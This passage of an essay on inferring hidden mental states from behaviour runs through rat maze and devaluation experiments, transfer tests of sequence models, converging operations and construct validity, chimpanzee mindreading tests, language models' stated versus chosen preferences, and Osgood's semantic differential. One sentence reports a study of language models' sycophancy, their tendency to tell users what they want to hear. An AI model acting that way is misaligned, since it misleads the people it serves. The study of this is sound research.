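If the rats had spread out evenly, each path would have had four or five of them. Rats with a habit of running into the alley should have taken the paths next to it, 9 and 10, but only five rats took either. Neither account easily explains the nine rats that took path 1. Tolman and colleagues suggested that some of these rats would have gone further round if there had been more paths on that side.

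The rats may instead have been running towards the lamp, since doing so had led to food in training and the lamp was still lit in the test. Tolman and colleagues replied that the rats had faced the lamp head-on in training, whereas from path 6 it was 50 degrees to one side. If path 6 was still similar enough to training to attract the rats, paths 5 and 7 should have attracted them too, since the lamp was 40 and 60 degrees to one side of those. But only five rats took either path.

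This argument also counts against the map explanation. Kim reports that Gentry, Brown and Kaplan pointed out in 1947 that rats using a map should have clustered around path 6, because the neighbouring paths also led close to the food. The sharp peak at path 6 is therefore odd on either account, and Kim raises the possibility that it was due to chance.

Gentry and colleagues repeated the experiment with all 18 paths at full length. None of their rats took path 6, and 37.5% took path 9 or 10. The rats also didn't take the short cut when the experimenters moved the lamp or used a 40-watt bulb. Tolman and colleagues had predicted that more training would help, so Gentry and colleagues tested this by giving their rats nine more runs over five days. Afterwards, 30% took path 9 or 10 and still none took path 6.

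Poor learning of the route is unlikely to explain these failures. In a related 1948 experiment, Gentry, Brown and Lee trained 80 rats for 11 days in a maze with eight choice points, until the rats averaged only 0.35 errors per run. When the experimenters blocked the route and offered ten new paths, 52.5% of the rats took one of the two nearest to the old route, which led away from the food, and only 5% took the direct path.

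Other experiments that Kim reviews suggest that the rats may instead have been relying on a bias toward right turns, or on the lamp. In 1967 Young and colleagues used an enclosed maze that the rats couldn't see out of. The rats still preferred the paths on the side where the food had been, as they would if they had a map. But the trained route contained more right turns than left turns, and the preference disappeared when the experimenters added a left turn to balance them. In 2018 Wilson and Wilson tested people in a virtual copy of the original maze. With the lamp in place, four of 20 people took path 6, the most popular choice. With diffuse lighting and no lamp, only one of 20 did, and seven took path 9 or 10.

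Kim concludes that the sunburst maze mostly teaches animals to make particular responses, but does not claim that the idea of a cognitive map is wrong. Other experiments provide evidence for such maps. Tolman and colleagues chose a good kind of test, but their result didn't hold up, so it seems hard to justify how often the maze is still cited as evidence for cognitive maps.

### Is there a fact about what the rat learned?

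While these experiments were going on, Howard Kendler argued that the dispute behind them was empty. In *What Is Learned?* (1952), subtitled "A Theoretical Blind Alley", he treated both cognitive maps and stimulus-response associations as mere intervening variables. He thought that anyone asking which of them a rat has really learned was mistaking a convenient shorthand for a real thing, and that psychologists should instead find out which conditions change behaviour.

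Kendler's objection is persuasive when two theories predict the same behaviour in every situation. Tolman and colleagues had admitted that their own earlier theory was close to this. But people who disagree about what a rat has learned often disagree about what it will do next, for instance when it starts from the opposite arm of a cross-shaped maze. Ritchie, who had worked on the sunburst maze, defended the question of what a rat learns against Kendler in *The Circumnavigation of Cognition* (1953).

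Kendler could accept that the predictions differ and still refuse to say that the rat has a habit or a map inside it. He would then have to describe what the rat has learned by listing what it would do in each new situation. But the question "what is learned?" still has empirical content, because the habit and map answers lead to different lists.

### Making the reward unpleasant

The sunburst maze changed the route to the food, while a later method changes the food's value. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used this method in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981) to test whether a rat that presses a lever for food has learned anything about the food.

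The experimenters began by training hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. Another kind arrived from time to time, whatever the rats did. The experimenters then gave the rats an aversion to one of the two foods by pairing it with a drug that made them ill. For some rats this was the food they had pressed for, and for others it was the free food. The rats could not press for food during this stage. Finally, the experimenters gave them the lever again but delivered no pellets of either kind. The rats pressed less if they now disliked the food they had pressed for than if they now disliked the free food.

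A simple habit can't explain why the rat presses less. According to the law of effect, food strengthens the connection between the sight of the lever and pressing it during training, but the resulting habit contains no information about which food it was. Making the rat dislike that food later, away from the lever, should therefore leave the habit as strong as before. To press less, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces these pellets and that they are now unpleasant.

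The test would not work if the lever still delivered food, because even a rat with only a habit would press, taste the unpleasant pellet and gradually stop. The free food controls for the illness. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food they knew from the same box, so a general loss of appetite or a fear of the box should have affected both. The groups differed in whether the food they disliked was the one that pressing used to produce.

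This is stronger evidence about what the rat learned than the original lever presses were. The experimenter infers from the training that the rat may have learned that pressing produces a certain food, then predicts a change in pressing that the rat has had no chance to practise. The result fits Tolman's definition of an expectancy, but it doesn't show that the rat has anything like a map, because a connection between pressing and one kind of pellet, together with a dislike of that pellet, would be enough to produce it.

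The amount of training also matters. In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. Making the food unpleasant reduced pressing in the test for the first group but not for the second. Before the test, rats in both groups pressed the lever and collected food, so an observer could easily have explained their behaviour by the same expectation. That explanation seems right only for the rats that had made 100 presses.

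The rats in the second group may have lost the information that pressing produces those pellets, or they may have kept it while something else came to control the pressing. The test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it measures only whether the information affects what the rats do with the lever.

### New tasks for neural networks

Neural networks suit tests of this kind because an experimenter can copy a trained network as many times as she likes and give each copy a different new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with sequence models, which are trained to predict the next item in a sequence. They wanted to know whether a network that predicts well also uses the structure behind the sequences when it learns something new.

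Their simplest case is a marker on a line with five positions. It starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, moves right or stays put. The network's only input is the sequence of moves. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both leave the marker at position 2, so a network that keeps track of position should treat them alike. To test this, Vafa and colleagues give each position a label of 0 or 1 at random. They train a copy of the network further on 100 labelled examples and see which labels it gives to new sequences. They do this 100 times, each time with a fresh copy and new labels.

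If the network carries a representation of position over to the new task, two sequences that end at the same position should get the same label, whatever the labels happen to be. But a network could achieve that by answering 0 every time. Two sequences that end at different positions should therefore often get different labels. The two measures are

respecting position = P(same label | same position)

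distinguishing positions = 1 − P(same label | different positions)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative network. Every network they trained on the five-position line predicted a legal next move every time. Yet a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored only 0.48 for respecting position and 0.68 for distinguishing positions. An LSTM, an older type, scored 0.78 and 0.92. So two networks that did equally well on the original task differed considerably in how closely their behaviour on the new task followed position.

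The results for the board game Othello were worse. The transformer receives a list of moves, and the state it would need to track is the whole board. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no previous training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84.

Part of the explanation may be that the network represents less than the whole board. The trained transformer was worse at distinguishing two different boards when they allowed the same next moves (a score of 0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). A network trained only to predict the next move doesn't need to distinguish every board, just as a rat that always runs the same route doesn't need to know what lies on either side of it.

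Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to identify which player had more pieces. A transformer already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for one without that training. Although the network did badly on the stricter test, something it had learned from predicting moves was clearly useful for a question about the board.

### Orbits without forces

The most striking test concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. A network could do this in more than one way. The astronomer Johannes Kepler predicted orbits by treating them as ellipses, without a theory of the forces involved. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses by a force between the planet and the sun,

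*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant.

If the network represented the quantities in Newton's law, it should quickly learn to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points, but its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Five different samples gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't include distance.

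This test has a possible flaw, like the lamp in the sunburst maze. A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could calculate the force on it from its positions alone. A network that represented everything one can learn from an orbit might still fail. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this by including two force values from each test system in the training data. Within a system only the distance changes, so two values should be enough to work out the rest. They also gave the same task to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The result was Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible for a learner with the right information.

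They also ran a small test on three commercial language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 observations from each of five solar systems, with the force given for ten of the observations in each system. Most of the predictions were poor. This is weaker evidence, because the models were not told that the numbers were forces, and even a person who knew Newton's law might not have thought to use it.

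### What a failed transfer leaves open

The orbit network shows that very accurate prediction is not enough to establish that a network represents forces. If this network did represent them, it apparently couldn't use the representation in a task that called for forces directly. But a representation may exist without affecting the behaviour the experimenter chose to test, as with the rats that had made 500 presses.

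The failure may also be due to a feature of the experiment. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace it partly to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. Before training, the symbols for two neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for positions on opposite sides of the solar system. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network and found that it had only partly learned which positions were close together. They argue that a network that can't recover distances reliably is unlikely to recover a force that depends on distance.

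They then trained transformers on the coordinates themselves and varied how many past positions each network received. To find out what the networks represented, they used probes, which are small models trained to predict some property from a network's activations. When a network received only the last two positions, a probe could predict the force almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.999). When it received 100, the probe predicted the force less well (about 0.9) but predicted the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). The networks that received more positions also made better predictions.

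The original failure therefore doesn't show that transformers can't learn about forces. The orbit network may have represented space poorly. Vafa and colleagues could test only for the structure they had specified in advance, a limitation they acknowledge, so a network that used ellipses instead would also have failed the test.

Such explanations are worth taking seriously only if they lead to further tests. Tolman and colleagues said that the rats that missed the short cut needed more training. Two years later, Tolman suggested that too many repetitions of one path would leave a rat with a narrower map. Either could be true, and the rats that went on pressing after 500 rewards lend some support to the second. But a researcher who can choose between them after seeing the result can explain away any failure, so she needs to say in advance how much training is enough and how much is too much.

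Liu and colleagues did not repeat the transfer test, so we don't know whether their networks would use the forces or ellipses that the probes found. One test would be to knock a simulated planet into a different orbit halfway through a sequence. A network that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions should then predict badly, because those positions would come from two orbits, and it should recover only as newer positions replace the old ones. A network that calculates the force from the last two positions should predict accurately again almost immediately. If a network recovered that quickly, it could not have been relying on a single ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions, even if a probe could read one accurately from its activations.

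## Measuring one state in several ways

Most of the experiments so far relied on one kind of behaviour, such as choosing a path or pressing a lever. With a single measure, an experimenter can't easily tell whether a result reflects the state she is studying or some peculiarity of the measure. She can check by looking for signs of the same state in several measures that have little else in common.

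### Nine links or six

The psychologist Neal Miller gave an example in his 1959 chapter *Liberalization of Basic S-R Concepts*. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with salt solution. She can then measure how fast it presses a lever for water, how much it drinks, or how much bitter quinine she has to add to the water before the rat stops drinking. If each treatment affects each measure separately, she needs 3 × 3 = 9 links between treatments and measures. If all three treatments produce a single state, thirst, and thirst affects all three measures, she needs only 3 + 3 = 6.

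With two treatments and two measures, there are four links whether or not thirst is included. With three treatments and one measure, including thirst increases the number of links from three to four.

But the number of links matters less than the results that the single-state hypothesis rules out. Suppose an extra hour without water makes a rat drink 1 ml more and press the lever 3 more times a minute, while an extra gram of dry food makes it drink 2 ml more. If all these effects are proportional and work only through thirst, a gram of dry food must raise thirst twice as much as an hour without water, so it must also add 6 presses a minute. If each treatment had a separate link to each measure, the food could add any number of presses. The single-state hypothesis therefore makes a risky prediction even with two treatments and two measures, when it needs as many links as the alternative.

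Real effects are seldom proportional, since there is a limit to how much a rat can drink. But if more thirst never lowers any of the measures, the hypothesis still rules out two treatments ranking in opposite orders on different measures. For example, if salt makes rats drink more than a day without water does, it can't make them press the lever less than a day without water does.

Miller and two colleagues found a reversal of this kind for hunger in 1950. They damaged the ventromedial nucleus of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, and the rats ate until they were grossly obese. The amount they ate suggested extreme hunger, but they worked less hard for food than normal rats, and it took less quinine to put them off eating. A single state of hunger can't be both higher and lower than normal. The damage may have impaired whatever ends a meal, so that the rats ate more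 without wanting food more, but this new hypothesis needs its own tests.

Miller's group later found a region of the hypothalamus where electrical stimulation made rats eat at once and show the other usual signs of hunger. If hunger is unpleasant, turning the current off should have been rewarding. But the rats would also press a lever to turn it on, so the experiment couldn't settle the question.

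An experimenter could protect the single-state hypothesis by discarding whichever measure disagreed with the others. This would make her reasoning circular again, because she would be relying on that hypothesis to decide which measures were good. She needs a separate reason to discard a measure, such as evidence that the brain damage made it physically hard for the rats to press a lever.

A researcher also needs several ways to produce the state, and these can be hard to find. O'Kelly and Beck (1960), in *Water regulation in the rat*, wrote that the number of ways to control motivation was "indeed small". They controlled thirst by putting water or salt solution directly into rats' stomachs.

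### Words not seen or not said

Using several measures doesn't help if they all share the same weakness. Wendell Garner, Harold Hake and Charles Eriksen explained this in *Operationism and the Concept of Perception* (1956), using experiments in which people needed longer exposures to report taboo words flashed on a screen than neutral ones. Some psychologists concluded that the mind defends itself by not perceiving taboo words, but people might have seen the words and been reluctant to say them to an experimenter.

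Asking people to write the words down instead wouldn't settle this, because they might be just as reluctant to write them. Garner and colleagues suggested separating the word people see from the word they have to say. People could learn a code in which they say a neutral word when they see a taboo one, and the other way round. The two explanations then make different predictions about which words will need longer exposures:

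| Word shown | Word to say | If people fail to see taboo words | If people avoid saying taboo words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | Short | Short |
| Taboo | Taboo | Long | Long |
| Taboo | Neutral | Long | Short |
| Neutral | Taboo | Short | Long |

The original experiments covered only the first two rows, where the explanations agree. Garner and colleagues used the term "converging operations" for a set of procedures that together rule out rival explanations that each would leave open alone. The method was harder to apply than to describe, and nine years later Natsoulas (1965), in *Converging Operations for Perceptual Defense*, was still reviewing attempts to separate a failure to perceive from a response bias.

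Converging operations also changed how psychologists thought about operational definitions. According to *Operationism again*, Grace argued in 2001 that mid-century psychologists had wrongly believed that one operation was enough to define a concept. Percy Bridgman, the physicist from whom they took the idea of operational definitions, had used several operations in his examples. Converging operations are especially useful for studying subjects who can't describe what they perceive, and Proffitt and Bertenthal (1990), in *Converging operations revisited*, recommended them for research on infants.

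### Validity without a standard

You can check a new ruler against a good one, but there is no such standard for anxiety or for what a rat expects. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed judging a measure by how well it fits into a network of laws connecting the state to its causes, to other states and to behaviour. For example, scores on an anxiety test should rise before surgery and fall after a sedative, and they shouldn't depend much on vocabulary. Checking such predictions is one way to collect the separate evidence that a hypothetical construct needs.

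Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a prediction can fail because the test does not measure the state, because the theory about the state is wrong, or because the experiment was badly designed. A researcher who responds by revising the theory should then test the revised version on new data.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske added the requirement that two measures of the same trait by different methods agree more closely than measures of different traits by the same method. This is stricter than Osgood and colleagues' requirement that an index vary together with an independent one. Suppose that a questionnaire measures both anxiety and shyness, and that people's friends also rate them on both traits. The two questionnaire scores might agree simply because some people tick "strongly agree" for everything, so each score should agree more closely with the friends' rating of the same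 trait than with the other questionnaire score.

A simple model shows why the comparison is useful. Suppose that each score combines a trait, a method effect and random noise:

score = *a* × trait + *b* × method + noise

Suppose each score is *a* times the trait, plus *b* times the method effect, plus noise. Suppose also that the traits, method effects and noise are all unrelated to one another, and that the traits, method effects and scores all have a variance of 1. Then two scores for the same trait by different methods have a correlation of *a*², and two scores for different traits by the same method have a correlation of *b*². Campbell and Fiske's requirement is then *a*² > *b*², so the trait must contribute more to the scores than the method does. In practice, traits such as anxiety and shyness are related, so some of the correlation between their scores may come from the traits rather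 than from a shared method.

*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression assessment, includes such a comparison. The scores recorded whether each of nine dimensions could be assessed under each of five protocols. The average correlation was 0.74 for the same dimension across protocols and 0.31 for different dimensions within a protocol, so the scores met the requirement. After the researchers subtracted each participant's average score, the correlations fell to 0.62 and −0.07, which shows that the agreement between different dimensions came mostly from participants whose scores were high or low overall.

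The results can also be hard to interpret. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares two questionnaires given to 25 language models, one measuring the "Big Five" personality traits developed for people and the other measuring traits designed for language models. The largest correlation between traits on the two questionnaires was 0.53, between boldness and extraversion. With only 25 models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant after correcting for the 25 pairs of traits compared. The questionnaires may measure different things, or the sample may be too small to show that they agree.

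### Does a chimpanzee know what another can see?

Miller's argument about links gives us a reason to prefer simpler descriptions, but a simpler description isn't necessarily true. In *Black box inference* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed an empirical test to decide between a model with an intervening variable and a model without one. He applied it to an experiment on conditioning and to the question of whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning whether they attribute mental states to others. He returned to the chimpanzees in his book *Ockham's Razors*, which Andrews (2016) discusses in *Snipping or Editing?*

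In experiments by Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, a subordinate chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for food. The subordinate avoided food that the dominant could see, or had seen someone hide, and went for food that the dominant hadn't seen. Hare and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand what others can see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk replied that the subordinate might only have learned how dominants behave when their heads and bodies point towards food. They also argued that an animal that represents seeing has to infer it from such cues, so any cue that could reveal its understanding could also be followed by an animal that doesn't represent seeing.

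Both sides claim that their account is simpler. Povinelli and Vonk's account assumes one fewer inner state because it leaves out the subordinate's beliefs about the dominant's mind. Tomasello and Call reply that an understanding of seeing explains many kinds of behaviour, whereas an animal that only follows cues would need a separate rule for each.

Sober's test doesn't depend on which account is simpler. It uses two tasks from a 2006 study by Alicia Melis and colleagues, in which chimpanzees could steal food from a human competitor. In one task they could reach through a clear tunnel or an opaque one, and in the other they could use a noisy trapdoor or a quiet one. They strongly preferred the opaque tunnel and the quiet trapdoor. If each preference comes from its own rule, then once we know which tasks the animals faced, success on one should tell us nothing about success on the other:

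P(success on both) = P(success with tunnels) × P(success with trapdoors)

Sober would say that the tasks "screen off" one success from the other. If a single state, such as the belief that the competitor might notice, contributes to both successes, chimpanzees that succeed on one task should be more likely to succeed on the other.

For example, suppose that 60% of chimpanzees have this belief and always choose the safer option, while the rest choose at random. Then 80% will succeed on each task. If the successes were unrelated, 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% would succeed on both, but here 60% + (40% × ¼) = 70% do. An experimenter who looked at each task separately would see only an 80% success rate on each, which fits either account. The correlation between the successes is 0.375, so she would probably need a few dozen chimpanzees to detect it.

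A correlation could also arise because some chimpanzees were, for example, more alert or less hungry than others. Finding no correlation wouldn't rule out a common state. If every chimpanzee had the belief to the same degree and made unrelated mistakes on the two tasks, success on one would be uncorrelated with success on the other.

Andrews objects more fundamentally that an animal that only follows cues could also connect the two tasks. It might have learned that it gets food when a competitor doesn't detect it, whether it hides behind a rock or keeps quiet. "Detection" here needn't involve a mind, since litmus paper detects acid. Such an animal would succeed or fail on both tasks together, just like one that understood seeing and hearing.

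Cecilia Heyes proposed a different test in 1998. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles and find that it can see through the red pair but not the blue. It would then meet people wearing the goggles. Since it has never watched anyone else wear them, it has no rule about how wearers behave, so if it steals from the person in blue goggles, it apparently understands that this person can't see. Andrews is unconvinced even by this, because the chimpanzee might have learned only that it can't *do* things while wearing the blue goggles, and might expect the same of others.

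I think Andrews's objection limits what Sober's test can show, but doesn't make it useless.

 

A correlation that alertness or hunger couldn't explain would be evidence that one inner state affects both kinds of behaviour, but it wouldn't show whether that state represents seeing and hearing or only the risk of detection. Some researchers are satisfied with the weaker conclusion. Andrews notes that Penn and Povinelli came close to this position in 2007, when they accepted that grouping outwardly different behaviour by the mental state behind it would count as mindreading.

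### What language models say they prefer and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which they show by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models, comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in concrete situations. If a single state produces both, the principles and the decisions should agree.

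Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, tested this with three Anthropic models. They first asked each model 300 times, in three wordings, what it would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 more often mentioned AI and creativity. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms, each holding 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's stated interests, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism, respectively. Tagliabue and Dung shuffled the rooms between sessions and gave the model a preview of every letter before it chose.

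In some sessions, the preferred room cost 20 coins to enter and the room with criticism cost 2. In others, entering the preferred room earned 2 coins and entering the room with criticism earned 20. The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its preferred room, over ten sessions per condition. Reading equally from all four rooms would give 25%.

| Model | Free choice | Preferred room costs most | Preferred room pays least |
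|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When the models could choose freely, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 behaved in line with their stated interests, but Sonnet 3.7 did not. Tagliabue and Dung argue that even 25% shows a strong preference when the preferred room costs ten times as much as the cheapest one. This seems too generous, because the models started with 200 coins, had no other use for them, and finished with at least 128 in 26 of the 28 sessions with a recorded balance. They also paid to enter a room rather than to read each letter, so the price did little to limit their choices.

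The alternatives to the preferred room were also rather unattractive. A model that would choose any open-ended conversation over repetitive tasks or insults would produce much the same result, whatever interests it had stated. Adding a room with another model's favourite topics could test this. By Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, a model's choices should match its own stated interests better than they match another model's.

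Question format can strongly affect how closely statements and choices agree. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs, then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose a side. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the questions about values but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When models could give neutral answers in both parts, many models' correlations fell to zero or below because they gave so few definite answers.

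Leaving out comparisons where a model has no clear preference may be reasonable. But a researcher who tried all three formats and reported only the one with the highest correlation would be choosing her measures by whether they agreed. Mahajan and colleagues report all three and conclude that the correlation depends strongly on the procedure.

Two measures can also disagree so much that a single state is unlikely to explain both. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given annual tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000. When they asked it for the highest tax worth paying for a household earning $100,000, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. If one valuation produced both kinds of answer, the model should have voted no at $3,000.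 It may just tend to vote yes, which Alexander and Kling plan to test by changing the order of the options.

Two measures can also agree because one influenced the other. When a model answers a question about itself and then makes a choice in the same conversation, its answer becomes part of the input for the choice. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' self-reports agreed with their sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear) within the same conversation but not across separate ones, and attributes the agreement to this kind of priming. Tagliabue and Dung avoided this problem by asking about interests before the sessions in the building.

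Separate conversations don't remove the influence of the training text, however. Suppose a model has learned from many stories in which an AI says it loves discussing consciousness, and from many others in which an AI chooses such discussions. It could learn to continue both kinds of story without a single state that affects both its statements and its choices. The two measures would agree because the same culture produced both kinds of story. Alexander and Kling raise the related worry that models trained on the economic literature may have learned which answers are expected on the tests.

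This makes agreement between a language model's statements and choices weaker evidence than agreement between Miller's measures of thirst, because a rat hasn't read about how a thirsty rat should respond to quinine. Experimenters could reduce the problem by using preferences that the training text couldn't contain. For example, they could invent several topics, train copies of a model to choose different ones, and then ask each copy in a new conversation which topic it prefers. If the copies' answers matched the choices they were trained to make, stories about AI could not explain the match, because no story would link those topics to a preference.

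## Osgood's attempt to measure meaning

Charles Osgood wanted an index of what a word means to someone, so that he could compare different words and different people. He also had a theory of the inner state that the index was supposed to measure. He set out the theory in a 1952 article and again in a 1957 book with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum. He hoped that the index and the theory would support each other, but they turned out to be fairly easy to separate.

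### A small part of the reaction

The word "hammer" is nothing like a hammer, yet people who hear it can behave in ways that suit a hammer. Watson proposed that conditioning makes the word trigger the same reaction as the thing. Osgood and colleagues objected that words almost never do this. People don't normally start hammering when they hear "hammer". On an older view, the word calls up the idea of a hammer, but this leaves "idea" undefined. The philosopher Charles Morris, who had worked with Tolman, said that the word produces a "disposition" to respond as one would to the thing. Osgood and colleagues worried that "disposition" might become just another name for an idea.

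Their own account starts from the fact that some parts of a reaction attach to a new stimulus more easily than others. A rat shocked through its feet leaps, runs, urinates and becomes afraid. If a buzzer regularly comes before the shock, the parts of this reaction that take little effort and don't interfere with other behaviour attach to the buzzer first. The buzzer then makes the rat anxious, and the anxiety itself acts as a stimulus. The rat can learn to respond to it by turning a ratchet that prevents the shock, although turning a ratchet was never part of its reaction to the shock.

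Osgood thought words work in the same way. His example in the 1952 article was the word "spider". A child sees a spider, often while other people are acting frightened, and reacts with a good deal of fear. If she hears the word at such times, a reduced version of that reaction attaches to it. The word can then prompt behaviour she has never directed at a spider, such as leaving a room because someone says there is one in it or, as an adult, turning down a job in a region known for spiders.

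Osgood called the reduced reaction a representational mediation process and wrote it *r*ₘ. It sits between the word and the behaviour:

word → *r*ₘ → behaviour suited to the thing

This also answers Tolman's objection to Guthrie that conditioning should make the rat respond to the string with something like eating. On Osgood's account, the string needs to produce only a small part of the reaction to food, and that part can prompt the rat to pull.

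We learn many words without encountering the things they name. Most six-year-olds understand "zebra", though few have seen a real one. They have seen pictures, and adults have told them that zebras have stripes and run like horses. Osgood and colleagues suggested that "zebra" takes on parts of the child's existing reactions to words such as "stripes" and "horse". They called such words "assigns" and thought that most words in ordinary use were assigns.

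Osgood and colleagues compared meaning to "other intervening variables, like emotion and intelligence". By MacCorquodale and Meehl's distinction, however, *r*ₘ is a hypothetical construct, because Osgood and colleagues claimed that it is a process in the person, perhaps a purely neural one, that was once part of a larger reaction. This claim has consequences beyond the behaviour it was meant to explain. If the meaning of a word depends on how someone has behaved towards the thing it names, people who grew up in happy and unhappy homes should differ in what "mother" means to them. An investigator could find out about the home before asking anything about the word.

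### The indices Osgood rejected

Besides validity, Osgood and colleagues had five requirements for an index of meaning. It had to give the same results no matter who collected them, and again when the measurement was repeated. It also had to detect differences in meaning as fine as those people make when they talk, allow comparisons between any two people or words, and not take too long.

Physiological measures looked the most objective. In the 1930s, experimenters found that imagining lifting an arm produces slight electrical activity in that arm's muscles, and that deaf people who didn't speak showed more activity in their finger muscles than hearing people did while working on the same problems. But nobody could tell from the recordings what a word meant to the person, and nobody had shown that meaning required the muscle activity. Osgood remarked in 1952 that such measures still used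 introspection as their criterion. The experimenter matched the recording to a thought of lifting an arm, but had only the person's word that the thought had occurred.

Gregory Razran measured his own salivation in response to words for saliva in several languages. He salivated most to the word in Russian, his childhood language, second most to the English word, and less to words in three languages he knew only slightly. This suggests that salivation depends on how familiar or meaningful a word is, but it would be hard to measure the meaning of a word like "symphony" this way. The skin's electrical response to emotion, which comes from sweating, applies to more words. Osgood and colleagues accepted that it reflects some of what a word means, but they complained that the two most relevant experiments were methodologically weak and that connecting people to the apparatus was a nuisance.

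Generalization between related words was closer to Osgood's theory. An experimenter conditions a reaction to one word and then checks whether another word also produces it. Razran found in 1939 that reactions spread more from "style" to "fashion", which means something similar, than from "style" to "stile", which sounds the same. Another experimenter found that as children get older, similarity of meaning matters more and sound matters less. These results are good evidence that something other than the sound of the word controls the reaction. But each measurement is relative to the word used in training. The method can show that "joyful" is closer to "happy" than "smooth" is, but it can't compare that difference with a difference among words tested against "boulder".

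Clyde Noble proposed in 1952 to measure a word's meaning by the average number of other words that people could write in response to it in 60 seconds. Osgood and colleagues called this "as simple as it is ludicrous". By Noble's measure, "jelly", "jewel" and "heaven" had nearly the same score, and so presumably nearly the same meaning. Osgood's group argued that Noble had measured how many associations a word has, and that an association need not reveal a meaning. For example, "black" makes people think of "white", and someone may answer "Sally" to "Mary" only because the two sisters are usually together, whether or not he likes Mary.

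The obvious alternative is to ask people what a word means to them. Osgood and colleagues thought the answers were probably valid but very hard to compare. Some people also have trouble answering. When one of the three researchers tested brands of ice cream, most tasters could offer little beyond "creamy" and "tasty", but the same people quickly made many judgements when he gave them scales to mark.

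### Seven steps between opposites

Osgood and colleagues called their scales the semantic differential. A person sees a word, such as "father", above a set of seven-position scales, each with an adjective at one end and its opposite at the other. On the scale from happy to sad, the positions mean extremely, quite or slightly happy, neither or both equally, and slightly, quite or extremely sad.

The method grew out of research on synaesthesia, in which people see colours or shapes when they hear music. Osgood and two colleagues found that 100 students, not selected for such experiences, made the same connections when they had to choose between words. For example, 96% matched "loud" with "large". Scales that looked different might therefore measure much the same thing, so Osgood and colleagues used factor analysis to find out how many separate things the scales measured. If people rate the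 same words as kind, clean and beautiful, factor analysis replaces these scales with one underlying quantity, or factor. Each scale's correlation with the factor is called its loading.

For the first analysis, they read 40 nouns to about 200 students, who wrote down the first adjective that each noun brought to mind. Osgood and colleagues made 50 scales, mostly from the commonest adjectives. Another 100 students then rated 20 concepts, including "lady", "sin", "tornado" and "America", on every scale, which came to 1,000 ratings each. Three factors accounted for almost half of the variance:

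| Factor | Scales with the highest loadings | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad, nice–awful, beautiful–ugly | 34% |
| Potency | large–small, strong–weak, heavy–light | 8% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive, sharp–dull | 6% |

The second analysis used the same 50 scales but no concepts. Forty students saw two pairs of opposites at a time, such as sharp–dull and relaxed–tense, and chose which word of the second pair went better with "sharp". They did this for all 1,225 combinations. Osgood and colleagues then rotated the new factors to match the old ones as closely as possible, and compared the positions of the 50 scales on them with their loadings in the first study. The correlation was 0.97 for evaluation, 0.68 for activity and only 0.45 for potency. The rotation inflates these figures, but Osgood and colleagues argued, reasonably, that no rotation could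 have produced such a match if the scales had been randomly related.

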